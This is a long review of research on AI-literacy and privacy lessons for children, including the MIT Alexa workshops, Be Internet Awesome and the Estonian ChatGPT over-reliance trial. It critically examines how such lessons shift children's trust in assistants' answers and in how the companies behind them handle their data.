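Children can also learn how an assistant works by building part of one. Van Brummelen and colleagues at MIT taught families to program Alexa and asked whether this had changed their trust in assistants.

### Two days of programming Alexa

The researchers ran two workshops on Zoom for children aged 11 to 18 and their parents. Each workshop lasted two days, with about three and a half hours of sessions a day. On the first day, families wrote Alexa skills (apps) by joining blocks on a screen instead of typing code.

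The children's first skill answered questions about carbon footprints. They chose the name that opens the skill, listed several ways a user might ask for the same thing so that Alexa could recognise the request, and then connected the blocks that set Alexa's reply. For a second skill, they also marked the information Alexa should pick out of a sentence, such as the number of miles someone drives, and used it to calculate a footprint. Those who finished early could try a third skill that asked follow-up questions.

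A child who programs an Alexa skill learns that an assistant needs example phrases and that a programmer decides what a skill does with them. She learns less about how Alexa finds the answer to a question about sharks, because her skill gives only the answers she has programmed.

On the second day, which covered "societal impact", instructors gave presentations on sustainability and on how technology influences people's thinking. Small groups then proposed ways for technology to help with environmental problems. The timetable in *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues, 2023) lists no session on what Amazon does with recordings.

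Participants filled in a survey before the workshop, another after the programming and a third at the end. Twenty-seven children, with an average age of about 14, and 19 parents completed the first survey, while 21 children and 14 parents completed the last. The study had no comparison group.

The families were probably keener on technology than most. They had volunteered through education mailing lists, 57% of participants had already written text-based code, and 54% had learned about AI before.

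### Which way trust moved

The surveys used five-point scales that ran in different directions. A 5 meant "always correct" when participants rated how often Alexa would be right about recent events, but "always wrong" when they rated whether assistants in general say things that are right or wrong, so a lower number on the second scale meant more trust.

The study's conference paper describes a change from 4.00 to 3.75 in ratings of Alexa's correctness as an increase in trust. *Empowering K-12 Students to Understand and Design Conversational Agents* (Van Brummelen, 2022) reports it as a decrease, which matches the survey form. The conference paper also states that trust rose in every main group, but that claim is doubtful if it rests on the same misreading.

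The table shows the main statistically significant changes. One workshop was for families in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Singapore, and most of its participants were American. The other was for families in Indonesia, Iran, Japan and India, and most of its participants were Indonesian.

| Who answered | What they rated | Change | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly American workshop, 16 people | Alexa's correctness about the news (5 = always correct) | 4.00 to 3.75, over both days | Fell |
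| Children in the mostly Indonesian workshop, 11 | "I trust conversational agents" (5 = strongly agree) | 3.27 to 3.64, after programming | Rose |
| People who had never learned about AI, 17 | What assistants say (5 = always wrong) | 2.88 to 2.47, after programming | Rose |
| Children in both workshops, 20 | What assistants say (5 = always wrong) | 2.60 to 2.35, after the societal-impact day | Rose |

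Trust rose in three of the four rows, but few people changed their answers. The average fall of 0.25 among 16 people in the first row totals four points, and the test results are consistent with four people each lowering their rating by one point and the other 12 not changing theirs. By the same reasoning, four people account for the change in the second row and five for the change in each of the last two.

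If the workshop had no effect and people who changed their minds were equally likely to move up or down, four people would all move the same way 12.5% of the time, and five would do so about 6% of the time. By this exact calculation, none of the four changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers used standard tests that are less reliable when so few answers change.

The researchers also made many comparisons. Three questions about trust in assistants, three possible pairs of surveys and four main groups (children, parents and the two workshops) allow 36 comparisons, of which almost two would pass the 5% threshold by chance alone. The researchers also divided participants by gender, language and previous experience, and they don't mention correcting for the number of tests in their description of the analysis.

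Even if the fall in ratings of Alexa in the mostly American workshop was real, participants may not have become better at judging it. They also lowered their ratings of how often parents and friends would be right about the news, although the workshop had taught them nothing about the accuracy of either. This looks more like general scepticism, or a change in how participants used the scale.

After the programming, people in the mostly American workshop rated Alexa as less competent (from 2.43 to 2.95, where 5 meant "incompetent"). People in the mostly Indonesian workshop rated it as more dependable, as did people who had never learned about AI (from 3.47 to 3.88, where 5 meant "dependable"). The workshops were held separately, so the difference between them could come from what happened in each session rather than from the participants' countries.

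We can't tell which of these changes were improvements, because the researchers did not measure how often Alexa was right. Participants trusted Alexa to be correct about the news more than they trusted their parents or friends, which the researchers suggest may be a sign of too much trust. But Alexa may be more reliable about the news than a 13-year-old's friends.

### The reasons people gave

The researchers also asked participants to explain in their own words whether and why their opinions had changed. Of the answers, 24% described a change in trust, 63% described no change, and the rest were unclear. Among children, 23% described a change in trust, which probably means five out of 22.

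Among participants who had changed their minds, the topic mentioned most often was where an assistant gets its information, such as the internet or data from people. Others mentioned how programmers build assistants, or said more generally that they had learned something. The researchers recommend that teachers who want to encourage appropriate trust emphasise these topics.

This is some of the most direct evidence that teaching people how assistants work affects their trust in the answers, but it is weak. Participants were asked whether their opinions had changed "since going through the activities", which invited them to credit the lessons. They had also cited sources of information as the most common reason for their opinions before they did any programming. The workshop may have taught them more about something they already considered important, or it may just have reminded them of it.

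The survey answers provide little evidence about whether participants trusted Alexa with their data. None of the rating questions asked what participants would be willing to tell it. The conference paper's summary lists "what agents do with this information" among the things participants said they had learned about. The paper later describes this topic as how assistants understand the information people give them, although the summary's wording sounds like a concern about privacy.

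Children's comments about integrity might offer a clue to their trust in how data is handled, since a company's honesty matters to that trust, but the two sources conflict. The conference paper reports that integrity made up 47% of the reasons children gave for changes in trust, while the thesis reports 0%. Both report that nobody mentioned benevolence.

### Other workshops, other results

An earlier Alexa workshop was longer, running for two and a half hours a day over five days (Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng, 2021, *Alexa, Can I Program You?*). Its 47 students were aged 11 to 18 and came from American schools in low-income areas. They learned programming skills, discussed AI ethics, and learned how systems that follow fixed rules differ from those that learn from examples.

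After students learned how Alexa worked, their average rating of its intelligence rose from 5.6 to 6.0 on a seven-point scale, although the researchers had expected it to fall. Students also felt closer to Alexa (from 3.0 to 3.5). They may have discovered that it was more complicated than they had thought. Amazon's education programme helped to fund the project, and 12 students received a free Echo speaker, which may also have made them feel warmly towards Alexa.

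The average rating of trustworthiness, 5.3 beforehand, did not change significantly. But students' descriptions of AI became somewhat more accurate, with more references to learning from data and fewer to machines being like humans.

After the workshop, students' ratings of Alexa's trustworthiness correlated strongly with their ratings of its friendliness, but only moderately with their ratings of its intelligence. Some students may therefore have taken "trustworthy" to mean something like "nice", in which case a lesson could improve their judgement of Alexa's answers without changing their trustworthiness ratings.

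In another MIT workshop, students created assistants with Convo, a system that lets people program by speaking. Zhu found that the students tended to think assistants were less intelligent afterwards, the opposite of the result with Alexa.

Lessons about robots have lowered trust more clearly. *How does my robot know who I am?* (DiPaola, 2021) examines a curriculum for children aged 9 to 12 that covered robot conversation, computer vision and the effects of social robots on society. Children who took the part on societal impact generally trusted their own robot less afterwards.

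In *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change when training and coding*, Druga and Ko had children aged 7 to 12 train their own machine-learning models and use them in programs. The children became more sceptical of some abilities of smart devices. According to Ozturk and colleagues, they also began to attribute a machine's decisions to the people who program it rather than to the machine. That idea could help with both kinds of trust, since people choose what a machine learns from and what it records.

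### Why lessons can raise or lower trust

Some of this disagreement probably comes from what the children did. A child who writes her own skill sees Alexa at its most predictable, because the skill does what she programmed it to do. When it fails, the fault often seems to be hers. In the two-day workshop, 39% of participants' comments about what they found hard mentioned debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Someone who spends an afternoon correcting her own mistakes may well come to see Alexa as more dependable.

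Training a model makes a machine's limits easier to see. Suppose a boy trains a program to recognise cats using only photographs of ginger cats, and it fails to recognise a black one. He can see that the program depends on its examples, and he has a reason to ask what examples other systems learned from.

The label "societal impact" covers both lessons that can encourage caution and lessons that can encourage trust. A lesson about how a robot might deceive or manipulate its owner gives children a reason for caution, much as children trusted a robot less after an experimenter described what it lacked. The MIT families instead discussed how technology could help solve environmental problems, and the children's trust in what assistants say rose slightly.

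The same activities can also lead children to different conclusions, depending on their ages and earlier beliefs. In *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Park and Breazeal, 2019), preschool children trained robots and played with them. Afterwards, the younger children came to see robots as toys that were smarter than themselves, while the older ones saw them more as people who were not as smart as themselves.

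A good lesson should sometimes move children's trust in opposite directions. If a girl believes that Alexa is always right and her brother believes that it is useless, accurate teaching should lower her trust and raise his. Their average might not change, even though both are better calibrated. An unchanged average, as in the five-day workshop, can therefore mean either that a lesson had no effect or that it helped children who started with opposite mistakes. To find out which, researchers would need to compare each child's rating with the assistant's actual reliability.

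### Designing a trustworthy chatbot

Ozturk and colleagues asked 115 learners, aged about 8 to 18, to make chatbots that deserved trust. The learners built 119 chatbots. They wrote each chatbot's purpose and rules, and used sliders to set features such as how certain it sounded (confidence) and how openly it explained its limits (transparency). Then they tested each chatbot, let classmates try it, and revised it.

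The table shows the average final settings, where 1 is low and 3 is high.

| Learners | Chatbots | Confidence | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Aged 10 to 13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| Aged 14 to 18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Younger learners made their chatbots sound more certain, while the oldest made theirs more open about their limits. In interviews, pupils aged 10 to 13 tended to call a chatbot trustworthy if it did what they had built it to do. Those aged 14 to 18 more often wanted it to admit uncertainty and explain itself.

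These differences may not come from age. The youngest learners used a simpler version during three weeks of school lessons, the middle group attended a two-day camp, and the oldest met online over six weeks. The researchers did not ask the youngest directly about trustworthiness and relied on teachers' reports instead. One teacher described a discussion in which pupils said they could not trust a chatbot based on a character from a class story because the character had eaten an entire picnic.

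A child who gives a chatbot a high confidence setting may still know that confidence is different from accuracy. One pupil turned confidence "way up" for a chatbot designed to be wrong, and chose a medium setting for a school chatbot so that users could correct it. This pupil understood that a machine can sound sure and be mistaken, which users of assistants need to know.

The software also taught learners that better instructions prevent false replies, which may not hold elsewhere. It graded their instructions without telling them. If the instructions were vague or inconsistent, it replaced the chatbot's reply with a fluent but false one. It stopped inserting errors once the instructions improved. The aim was to expose learners to plausible mistakes, as they would encounter with a real chatbot.

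One pupil saw a chatbot make many errors, added a rule telling it to always double-check information, and said this "helped a lot". The rule may have worked partly because it satisfied the software's grader. A real chatbot can still get facts wrong even with clear instructions, so a pupil who relied on such a rule at home might trust the answers too much.

In surveys before and after the workshops, the two older groups reported large gains in their understanding of AI and their awareness that chatbots make things up. Some still built chatbots that sounded as certain as possible. Ozturk and colleagues conclude that teaching children that AI can be wrong may not be enough to make them check its answers or design chatbots that express doubt.

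The software had no privacy setting, so a child could not easily design a chatbot that forgets what people tell it, even if the child thought a trustworthy one should. The researchers acknowledge this limit. Their study, like the Alexa workshops, is mainly about trust in an assistant's answers.

### What AI literacy teaches about data

The workshops reflect a broader habit in AI education of using "data" to mean what a machine learns from, rather than what a company learns about its users. Van Brummelen's thesis reproduces an influential list of 17 AI-literacy competencies by the researchers Duri Long and Brian Magerko. Three of them have "data" in their names:

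- data literacy
- learning from data
- critically interpreting data

Another item on the list covers sensors, which could include the microphone in a smart speaker. No item is specifically about how long a company keeps a child's words, who can review them or how to delete them. A teacher could cover these questions under "ethics", but two schools that follow the list could teach very different amounts about them.

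Van Brummelen's framework for teaching about assistants contains 40 concepts in five groups. These include how an assistant understands language, how it manages a conversation, data access and context, and interaction between people and assistants. Most of the groups concern how to make an assistant work, as expected in a framework for teaching students to build one.

Lessons on training data can help a child judge an assistant's answers. If she knows that the model was trained on text from the internet, she can expect it to repeat common mistakes and to have little information about her school. But such lessons do not tell her who can review what she says to the assistant.

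Most of the children interviewed for Andries and Robertson (2023), *Project update*, did not realise that other people at home, or staff at the company that made their speaker, could review what they had said to it. Many were horrified by the idea. The researchers, based in Edinburgh, were working with teachers and children on materials for Scottish schools that would explain how smart speakers work and what the real privacy risks are.

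### Changes that need no lesson

Children in the Alexa workshops learned how an assistant works, but they also spent hours using one, met friendly instructors and succeeded at something difficult. Any of these could have raised their trust. A weekend of casual Alexa use without lessons might have had the same effect.

Children's trust ratings can also change when the survey is repeated, even if nothing has happened in between, because a child's answer to "I trust conversational agents" depends partly on her mood and on how she reads the scale that day. Children who give unusually high or low ratings the first time therefore tend to give ratings closer to the average the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

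Suppose the average rating is 4 and the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.6. If their average and spread stay the same, the expected second rating is

4 + 0.6 × (first rating − 4).

Even without a lesson, children who first answered 5 will average 4.6 the next time, and those who first answered 2 will average 2.8. The most trusting children will seem to have become more cautious and the most suspicious ones more trusting, as they might after a successful lesson in calibration.

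Dropout may also have distorted the results, because fewer children completed the last Alexa survey than the first. If some left because their Alexa skills did not run, the last survey missed the children with the most reason to think Alexa unreliable.

A waiting list would deal with the first two problems. Researchers could randomly choose half the families to take the workshop now and half to take it a month later, and survey everyone on the same days. Regression to the mean would affect both halves equally. The waiting families could spend the same hours playing with Alexa, to separate the effect of the explanation from that of using the device.

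## Trials of lessons about data collection and privacy

The Alexa workshops taught children how an assistant works but covered little of what its maker does with their words. Privacy lessons come closer to that subject, and researchers have tested a few in controlled studies. Such a lesson can change what children know about data collection, how much it worries them, what they intend to share and what they actually share. Researchers should measure each of these separately, because a child who can define "personal data" may still type her address into a form.

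### Google's curriculum

Google offers schools a free curriculum called Be Internet Awesome for children aged 8 to 12. Its five lessons cover sharing with care, not falling for fakes, keeping secrets secure, being kind and talking to an adult when in doubt. In the 2018–19 school year, researchers tested it with American pupils in the fourth to sixth grades, most of whom would have been 9 to 12. They matched schools in pairs and randomly chose one in each pair to teach the lessons. The other schools waited to teach them, although two had to teach other internet safety lessons in the meantime.

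After several schools dropped out or mixed up pupils' ID numbers, the researchers could compare 1,072 pupils in 14 schools. The second survey came 6 to 12 weeks after the lessons ended.

| Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Knowing what a "digital footprint" is | 2.09 |
| Knowing the signs of a safe website | 2.07 |
| Knowing what "catfishing" (using a false identity online) is | 1.99 |
| Knowing what "hacker" and "trolling" mean | No significant difference |
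| Feeling able to handle something upsetting online | 1.54 |
| Feeling able to handle someone being mean online | 1.34 |
| Privacy habits, such as checking settings | No significant difference |
| Asking a parent for help with an online problem | No significant difference |

The odds are the share of pupils who get a question right divided by the share who don't. If half the comparison pupils knew what a digital footprint was, an odds ratio of 2.09 would mean that about 68% of the pupils who took the lessons knew it.

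The lessons improved pupils' vocabulary and confidence, but pupils did not report more careful habits. The trial could have missed a modest change in habits because as few as 487 pupils answered some of the privacy questions, as many had never set up an account or posted anything. The pupils who took the lessons also knew more of the terms at the start, so the researchers had to adjust for that.

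A bigger problem for the question of assistants is that this survey measured privacy only in relation to other people. Its questions covered how often pupils checked their settings, who could see their posts, whether they considered the other people in a photo, and how risky it was to share passwords with friends. A pupil could give the ideal answer to every one without knowing that a company keeps what she tells its assistant, the same gap in knowledge that the Scottish children had.

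Google has since changed the programme, which now includes a world in the online game Roblox. *Be Internet Awesome Official Findings Report* (2026), from the American education-technology society ISTE, reviews how usable the current version is and how well it matches the society's standards. A favourable review of that kind doesn't show that pupils behave differently afterwards.

Few other lessons have had even one trial of this quality. The review *Cyber Security Educational Games for Children* (2025) found 57 papers reporting experiments on such games, five of which used a control group. Of the 23 that gave the timing of their final test, 14 held it on the same day as the game. In *Creating and Evaluating Privacy and Security Micro-Lessons for Elementary School Children*, Gao, Blinder and colleagues (2025) worked with teachers to develop 15- to 20-minute activities that fit into ordinary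 classes. Their evaluation examined how teachers used and adapted the activities, so it does not show what pupils later share.

### When a company offers a reward

Three Belgian researchers have studied children's dealings with companies more directly. In *Knowledge as a strategy for privacy protection*, Desimpelaere, Hudders and Van de Sompel (2020) examined how training in privacy literacy (understanding how companies collect personal data and how to protect it) affects what children disclose online. They then ran an experiment with 496 children aged 9 to 13 that recorded what the children actually disclosed, not just what they said they would.

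Desimpelaere, Hudders and Van de Sompel (2021) report in *Children's perceptions of fairness in a data disclosure context* that privacy literacy reduced children's disclosure of data. But when the company gave a reward for the data, the more literate children considered its practices fairer, and children who considered them fairer disclosed more. The researchers could not assign children's views of fairness, so the link between those views and disclosure is less certain than a direct effect of the reward would be.

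This matters for assistants because they always give something in return. A child who learns that her questions help the company may decide that free homework help is a fair exchange for them. That could be a reasonable decision, and the lesson on data collection would have made her more comfortable about sharing. Fun may have a similar effect. Research described by Penn State found that interactive apps and chatbots made people feel more playful and less concerned about privacy, though it did not involve children.

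A fall in disclosure doesn't show better judgement. Suppose a boy is willing to tell an assistant all of five harmless things, such as his homework topic, and four of five risky things, such as his address. After a lesson, he shares three of the harmless things and two of the risky ones. He discloses less, but the gap between his rates of sharing harmless and risky information is still 20 percentage points, so he is no better at telling which information to withhold.

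In interviews with 35 children aged 10 to 14 in Spain, most were already reluctant to give brands their personal information because they distrusted the brands, though some made exceptions for brands that seemed trustworthy. Those children need a lesson to give them a better way to decide which brands to trust with their information.

### Seeing what the speaker has stored

A teacher could show people what a company stores instead of telling them. European law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, but Amazon and Google supply voice assistant records as raw files that most people would struggle to read. In *Demystification of Technology*, Pins, Alizadeh and colleagues describe a free browser tool called CheckMyVA that guides users through requesting their data and turns the files into charts. One chart shows every command as a dot on a timeline. Others show which words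 the household used most, on which device and at what time of day.

The researchers developed the tool over three years with 35 households. The main participant in each was the adult who managed the account, and these adults were 33 years old on average. The researchers did not study children or anyone else in the home.

Most participants had never seen their data before. They felt reassured, largely because the records were mostly things like timers and music, which they did not consider sensitive. Some were surprised to find activity at night. Some wanted to check their privacy settings after seeing the charts, so the researchers added a link to the settings. Only a few kept using the tool unprompted, partly to look for funny replies.

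It is hard to say whether the reassurance was justified. The study had no comparison group, and its findings concern what people thought of their data more than what they said to their speakers afterwards. The charts also show what a company has stored but not how it uses that data. Participants had hoped to learn how far services exchanged their data, but they couldn't find this in the files. The researchers had too little data to make real examples of what a company might work out from a voice, so they used mock-ups, including one that estimated a person's mood and another that counted coughs and sneezes.

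A nine-year-old who saw only a list of songs might decide the recordings were harmless. If she also saw the mock-up about coughs, she would better understand why someone might want the recordings. Her trust could then reasonably rise or fall, depending on what the company promises and whether she believes it.

Some participants realised that by looking at the timeline they were monitoring other people in the household while they themselves were at work. If a lesson used a family's real records, a parent and child who opened the charts together might also learn things about each other that neither had meant to reveal. A teacher could avoid this by using an invented family's records.

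Such a display might also teach children too little about what to do next. Boerman, Strycharz and Smit compared three ways of encouraging Dutch adults to protect their privacy: making them aware of the threat, training them in effective protection, and reducing privacy fatigue, the weary feeling that protection is pointless. They randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive one, two, all three or none of these. The training made people more confident that they could protect themselves and that the measures would work. Only 465 people took part in the last survey, two months later.

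Other researchers have tested a panel that appears before the company receives a message. In an imitation of ChatGPT, it opens when a user tries to send a personal detail, such as a name or an address, and lets the user remove the detail, replace it with a false one or make it vaguer. The study had ten participants, too few to establish whether people keep protecting their personal details once the panel is gone. Still, a child may find a warning about a particular sentence easier to act on than a general lesson about data storage.

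### From data collection to doubt about answers

All of this concerns data trust. A lesson on data collection could also affect answer trust, if a child reasons from what the company gains to what its assistant might tell her. For that to improve her judgement, four things have to happen:

1. She learns that the company gains from what she says.
2. She works out what the company therefore wants.
3. She treats this as a reason to doubt the assistant's answers.
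4. She doubts the answers that the company has a reason to slant, and goes on believing the others.

If seven children in ten managed each step after completing the one before, only 24% would complete all four.

Children have much to learn about what companies gain from their data. Desimpelaere, Hudders and Van de Sompel interviewed nine children aged 8 to 11 and ten parents. The children took steps to protect their privacy, such as leaving a website, but mainly against malicious individuals rather than companies. They knew little about how companies collect data, whether by asking for it or by gathering it unnoticed. Teenagers, too, are often unaware that companies use their personal information commercially. The Be Internet Awesome trial suggests that children can learn and remember facts of this sort, although it didn't test these particular ones.

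Working out what the company wants is harder, because companies use data for different purposes. A company that keeps a girl's recordings to improve its speech recognition wants to understand her better, which she wants too, but one that uses them to choose advertisements wants her to buy something. If a teacher explains only that the company stores recordings, she has to guess why. The experiment with rewards suggests that a well-informed child may see a fair exchange where the teacher expected her to see a motive.

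A child who recognises a company's motive may still not use that knowledge. Advertising researchers have suggested that children need inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a first reaction, before they can use what they know about advertising to resist it. A child who can explain in class why a company wants her to buy a toy may forget this when she hears about the toy.

*Mind the Dark* (2025) reports a somewhat encouraging result from a lecture on manipulative design. Children were tested on three scenes from the game Dragon City before and after the lecture, which used other examples. In one scene, the game urged players to free a caged dragon by buying gems with real money, and its mascot asked those who declined whether they were sure they wanted to miss the offer. Fewer children were unsure how to respond after the lecture, and the researchers concluded that awareness had increased.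 However, the study had no comparison group, and a child who had started refusing everything would have looked as cautious as one who had learned to recognize manipulation.

Children may also think that the motive behind an assistant doesn't affect whether it is trustworthy. By the standard of the younger pupils Ozturk and colleagues interviewed, an assistant built to sell things would be trustworthy if it sold them.

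General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be enough to calibrate trust. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a survey of Chinese middle-school students, AI literacy had no statistically significant effect on trust in chatbots. Follow-up interviews with 15 of the students suggested that trust was high regardless of their other characteristics, and that students had overestimated their own literacy. A poor measure of literacy can hide a real relationship with trust, so this result is only weak evidence against the idea that teaching children about AI calibrates their trust.

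### Shopping advice and sums

Whether doubt about a company's motives improves a child's judgement depends on what the child asks. The case for doubt is strongest when the child asks what to buy. Haas and Keller (2021), in *'Alexa, Adv(ert)ise us!'*, point out that smart speakers lack the formal markers that separate advertising from other content in traditional media, so children may have serious difficulty telling product information from advertisements. The speaker also gives only one result at a time. If a boy asks for good football boots and hears a single brand, he may not consider any others.

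When Haas and Keller wrote, recognisable advertisements were still rare on smart speakers, except on the radio and music services people played through them. Persuasion was more likely to come from other sources, such as the skills that companies and other groups can create. They found a skill from a political party in the "news" section of Amazon's German skill store. A child who knows that the company profits from sales and can use her past requests to pick something she is likely to accept has a good reason to ask an adult or look at other shops.

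The argument is weakest for arithmetic and most geography. A company gains nothing by giving a child a wrong answer, such as 54 for seven times eight, and may lose a customer if it does. Whether it keeps a recording of her voice is almost no evidence of whether the answer is right. Recordings of children can even improve the answers, because the software learns to understand their voices.

The subject of a question also doesn't reliably show whether a commercial motive could affect the answer. "What is the capital of Peru?" and "Where is the nearest pizza restaurant?" are both geography questions, but a restaurant might pay to be the answer to the second. History questions are mostly free of commercial motives, but a company's interests could affect its assistant's answer when a pupil asks whether the company has ever broken the law.

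Suppose an assistant answers 20 questions. Four are about what to buy, and three of those answers recommend the company's product over a better one. The other 16 are about sums and capital cities, and one of those answers is wrong. The table counts a slanted recommendation as a wrong answer.

| Pupil | Shopping answers judged correctly (of 4) | Sums and capitals judged correctly (of 16) | Total (of 20) |
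|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Doubts all the shopping answers | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Doubts half of everything at random | 2 (on average) | 8 (on average) | 10 (on average) |

A pupil who doubts only the shopping answers makes two more correct decisions, while one who becomes suspicious of all the answers after the same lesson makes six fewer. The lesson doesn't help either pupil with the one wrong answer about a sum or capital city, because that mistake is unrelated to profit. A lesson on where the answers come from would be more useful for that.

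How much the lesson helps also depends on what children ask. A pupil who uses a chatbot only for homework might get hardly any answers that its maker has a reason to slant. Learning about data collection would mainly help her decide what to tell the chatbot.

Slanted advice is also hard to score, because a statement like "These boots are popular and have good reviews" can be true even though the assistant left out a better pair. A test that only asks pupils to accept or reject statements would miss this. The researcher could instead ask pupils whether they want to see other options before deciding, and check that they say yes more often about boots than about capital cities.

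### Measuring both kinds of trust

No one appears to have taught children about data collection and then measured both how well they judged an assistant's answers and what they were willing to tell it. We therefore don't yet know whether a data lesson leaves children's trust in the answers unchanged, improves it for shopping advice, or lowers it for everything.

Trust in a chatbot's information and willingness to confide in it can move in opposite directions. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) surveyed young adults before and after they helped design such tools. Their trust in chatbots' information and advice fell from 3.33 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, while their reported willingness to talk to a chatbot about themselves rose slightly, from 3.79 to 4.06 on a seven-point scale. This rise was tiny compared with the differences between participants,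 whose initial answers ranged from 1.5 to 6.25. The participants were also not children, and the project was not a lesson about data. Still, a researcher who had asked only about information would have reported falling trust and missed that participants were no less willing to confide.

A trial for children could randomly assign classes to one of three lessons: what the company stores, how the company makes money from it, or an unrelated topic. Afterwards, every pupil would judge shopping advice and school facts, some right and some wrong. They would also decide which details to give an assistant that asked for both harmless and risky ones. If only the lesson on money made pupils more careful about shopping advice, and they still believed the correct school facts, the result would support the argument that knowing a company's motive leads children to doubt its assistant where that motive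 applies, which has not yet been properly tested.

Disclosure is difficult to measure because researchers should not collect children's secrets to find out whether children give them away. They could record which boxes a pupil fills in and discard the contents. Classroom studies of chatbots understandably tend not to measure disclosure. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a trial of AI-literacy lessons, recorded whether students thought a chatbot's answers were correct and how confident they were. The researchers told students not to enter any personal information and did not look at the full conversations. This protected the students' privacy, but it meant that the trial could measure only their trust in the answers.

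## Classroom trials that measure reliance on chatbots

Before the 2026 school year, teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, watched an instructor ask an AI tool for a map of the world. The map spelled Mali as "Mail" and labelled Egypt "Sopth". The instructor recommended this demonstration as a way to keep children from trusting such tools too much, according to *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026). More and more American schools now let pupils experiment with chatbots, partly so they see failures like these.

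Many researchers also want lessons to explain chatbots' failures. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) concludes that AI literacy should prioritize how language models work, why they make things up and how to check what they write.

A pupil who has learned how a chatbot collects and uses data may catch its wrong answers or reject its right ones. Researchers have to show pupils both kinds of answer to find out which. A trial in Estonia did this, and one in France came close.

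### Eight puzzles and a text about ChatGPT

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an online trial, run in October 2024, with 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 to 19. Nineteen were randomly assigned to read a text on how ChatGPT works and how it fails. The other 17 read only the text's opening, a short introduction to what ChatGPT can do.

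The longer text explained that ChatGPT generates a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word. After "The dog is", for example, "furry" is more likely than "bottle". The text also explained how to write a good prompt, which is the request a user types. It used screenshots to illustrate ChatGPT's weaknesses, including errors in maths and logic, invented facts and a confident tone. It ended with tips, such as asking the same question several times and checking facts elsewhere. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on this text and 0.9 minutes on the short one. Neither text covered what OpenAI does with users' chats, so the trial is about answer trust only.

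Each pupil then worked through eight puzzles from a maths competition for younger pupils. A screenshot of ChatGPT's solution appeared below each puzzle. The solutions were right for four puzzles and wrong for four, but the instructions did not mention this. Pupils decided whether to use each solution, and those who declined chose from four other answers.

The discernment scores and everything below them in the table are calculations from the two groups' average rates.

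| | Longer text (19 pupils) | Short text (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (wrong solutions accepted) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Under-reliance (right solutions rejected) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Discernment | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |
| Correct decisions in the test, where ChatGPT was right half the time | 57% | 63% |
| Correct decisions if ChatGPT were right 95% of the time | 63% | 79% |

Pupils who had read the longer text rejected, on average, about 0.7 more of the four right solutions, a statistically significant rise in under-reliance. Over-reliance fell by only about 0.3 of a puzzle, which could easily be due to chance. Puppart and Aru report a p-value of 0.236 for that fall, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.47.

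With so few pupils, the true effects could be very different from those observed. The margin of error for over-reliance runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the text may have helped considerably or done harm. For under-reliance, it runs from a rise of 2 points to a rise of 33. If pupils' rates of over-reliance and under-reliance were unrelated, the margin of error for the difference in discernment would run from about 36 points worse to 15 points better. A trial would need roughly 250 pupils in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance as small as the one observed.

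### What the extra doubt would cost

The test made ChatGPT look much less reliable than a pupil would normally find it, because half its solutions were wrong. The last row of the table shows what would happen if pupils kept the same habits with an assistant that was right 95% of the time. For those who had read the longer text, the calculation is

0.95 × (1 − 0.368) + 0.05 × (1 − 0.487) = 0.63.

For those who had read the short text, it is

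0.95 × (1 − 0.191) + 0.05 × (1 − 0.559) = 0.79.

A pupil who accepted everything the assistant said would be right 95% of the time, more often than either group. Even if the small fall in over-reliance was real, the longer text would give better results only if the assistant were right less than about 29% of the time.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Pupils would probably reject fewer answers if the assistant kept being right, or if they asked it about capital cities instead of difficult puzzles.

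### Why pupils rejected right solutions

The text may simply have made pupils more doubtful of everything ChatGPT wrote, as some news lessons make people doubt true stories. Puppart and Aru think this does not fit their data well, because general doubt should also have reduced over-reliance, but the data do not rule it out. If the text made pupils 12 percentage points more likely to reject any solution, right or wrong, both results would fall well within their margins of error.

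The content of the text may also explain the result. It named maths and logic as ChatGPT's weak points, and all eight puzzles tested those skills. A pupil who remembered the warning had a reason to doubt every solution but no help in telling the right ones from the wrong ones. The explanation of next-word prediction didn't help with this either, since ChatGPT produced both kinds of solution in the same way. The warning might have improved discernment in a test that mixed puzzles with tasks ChatGPT does well, such as translation. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also describe the tasks on which ChatGPT is reliable.

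Some pupils may have rejected a solution because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves. The longer text ended with a reminder that ChatGPT is no replacement for thinking. A pupil who acted on this by declining a correct solution counted as under-reliant, even if she then worked out the same answer. She could not have selected it, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options to discourage pupils from declining every time without reading the solution.

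The researchers also left out five pupils who spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, but they describe no similar rule for the short text. Pupils who skip the reading may also be quick to accept whatever ChatGPT suggests, so removing them from only one group could have made that group look more skeptical of it than it was.

### Doubting an answer without finding a better one

Pupils who rejected a wrong solution usually did not find the right one. Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong solutions 69 times and chose the right answer in 22 of those cases (32%). Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. In a puzzle about two inaccurate clocks, 18 pupils rejected ChatGPT's solution, but only one of them got the answer right. Under the measures used here, all 69 rejections count as correct decisions.

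Many pupils also accepted errors they could have seen. In one solution, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils used its answer anyway. The misspelled map shows pupils that an AI tool can fail, but they can notice the misspelling without reading any working.

Taking longer over a decision did not clearly help either. Pupils who spent longer on the wrong solutions tended to reject more of them, and Puppart and Aru link over-reliance to fast thinking. But pupils who spent longer on the right solutions also tended to reject more of them. The longer text did not make pupils take more time or significantly change how confident they were in their answers.

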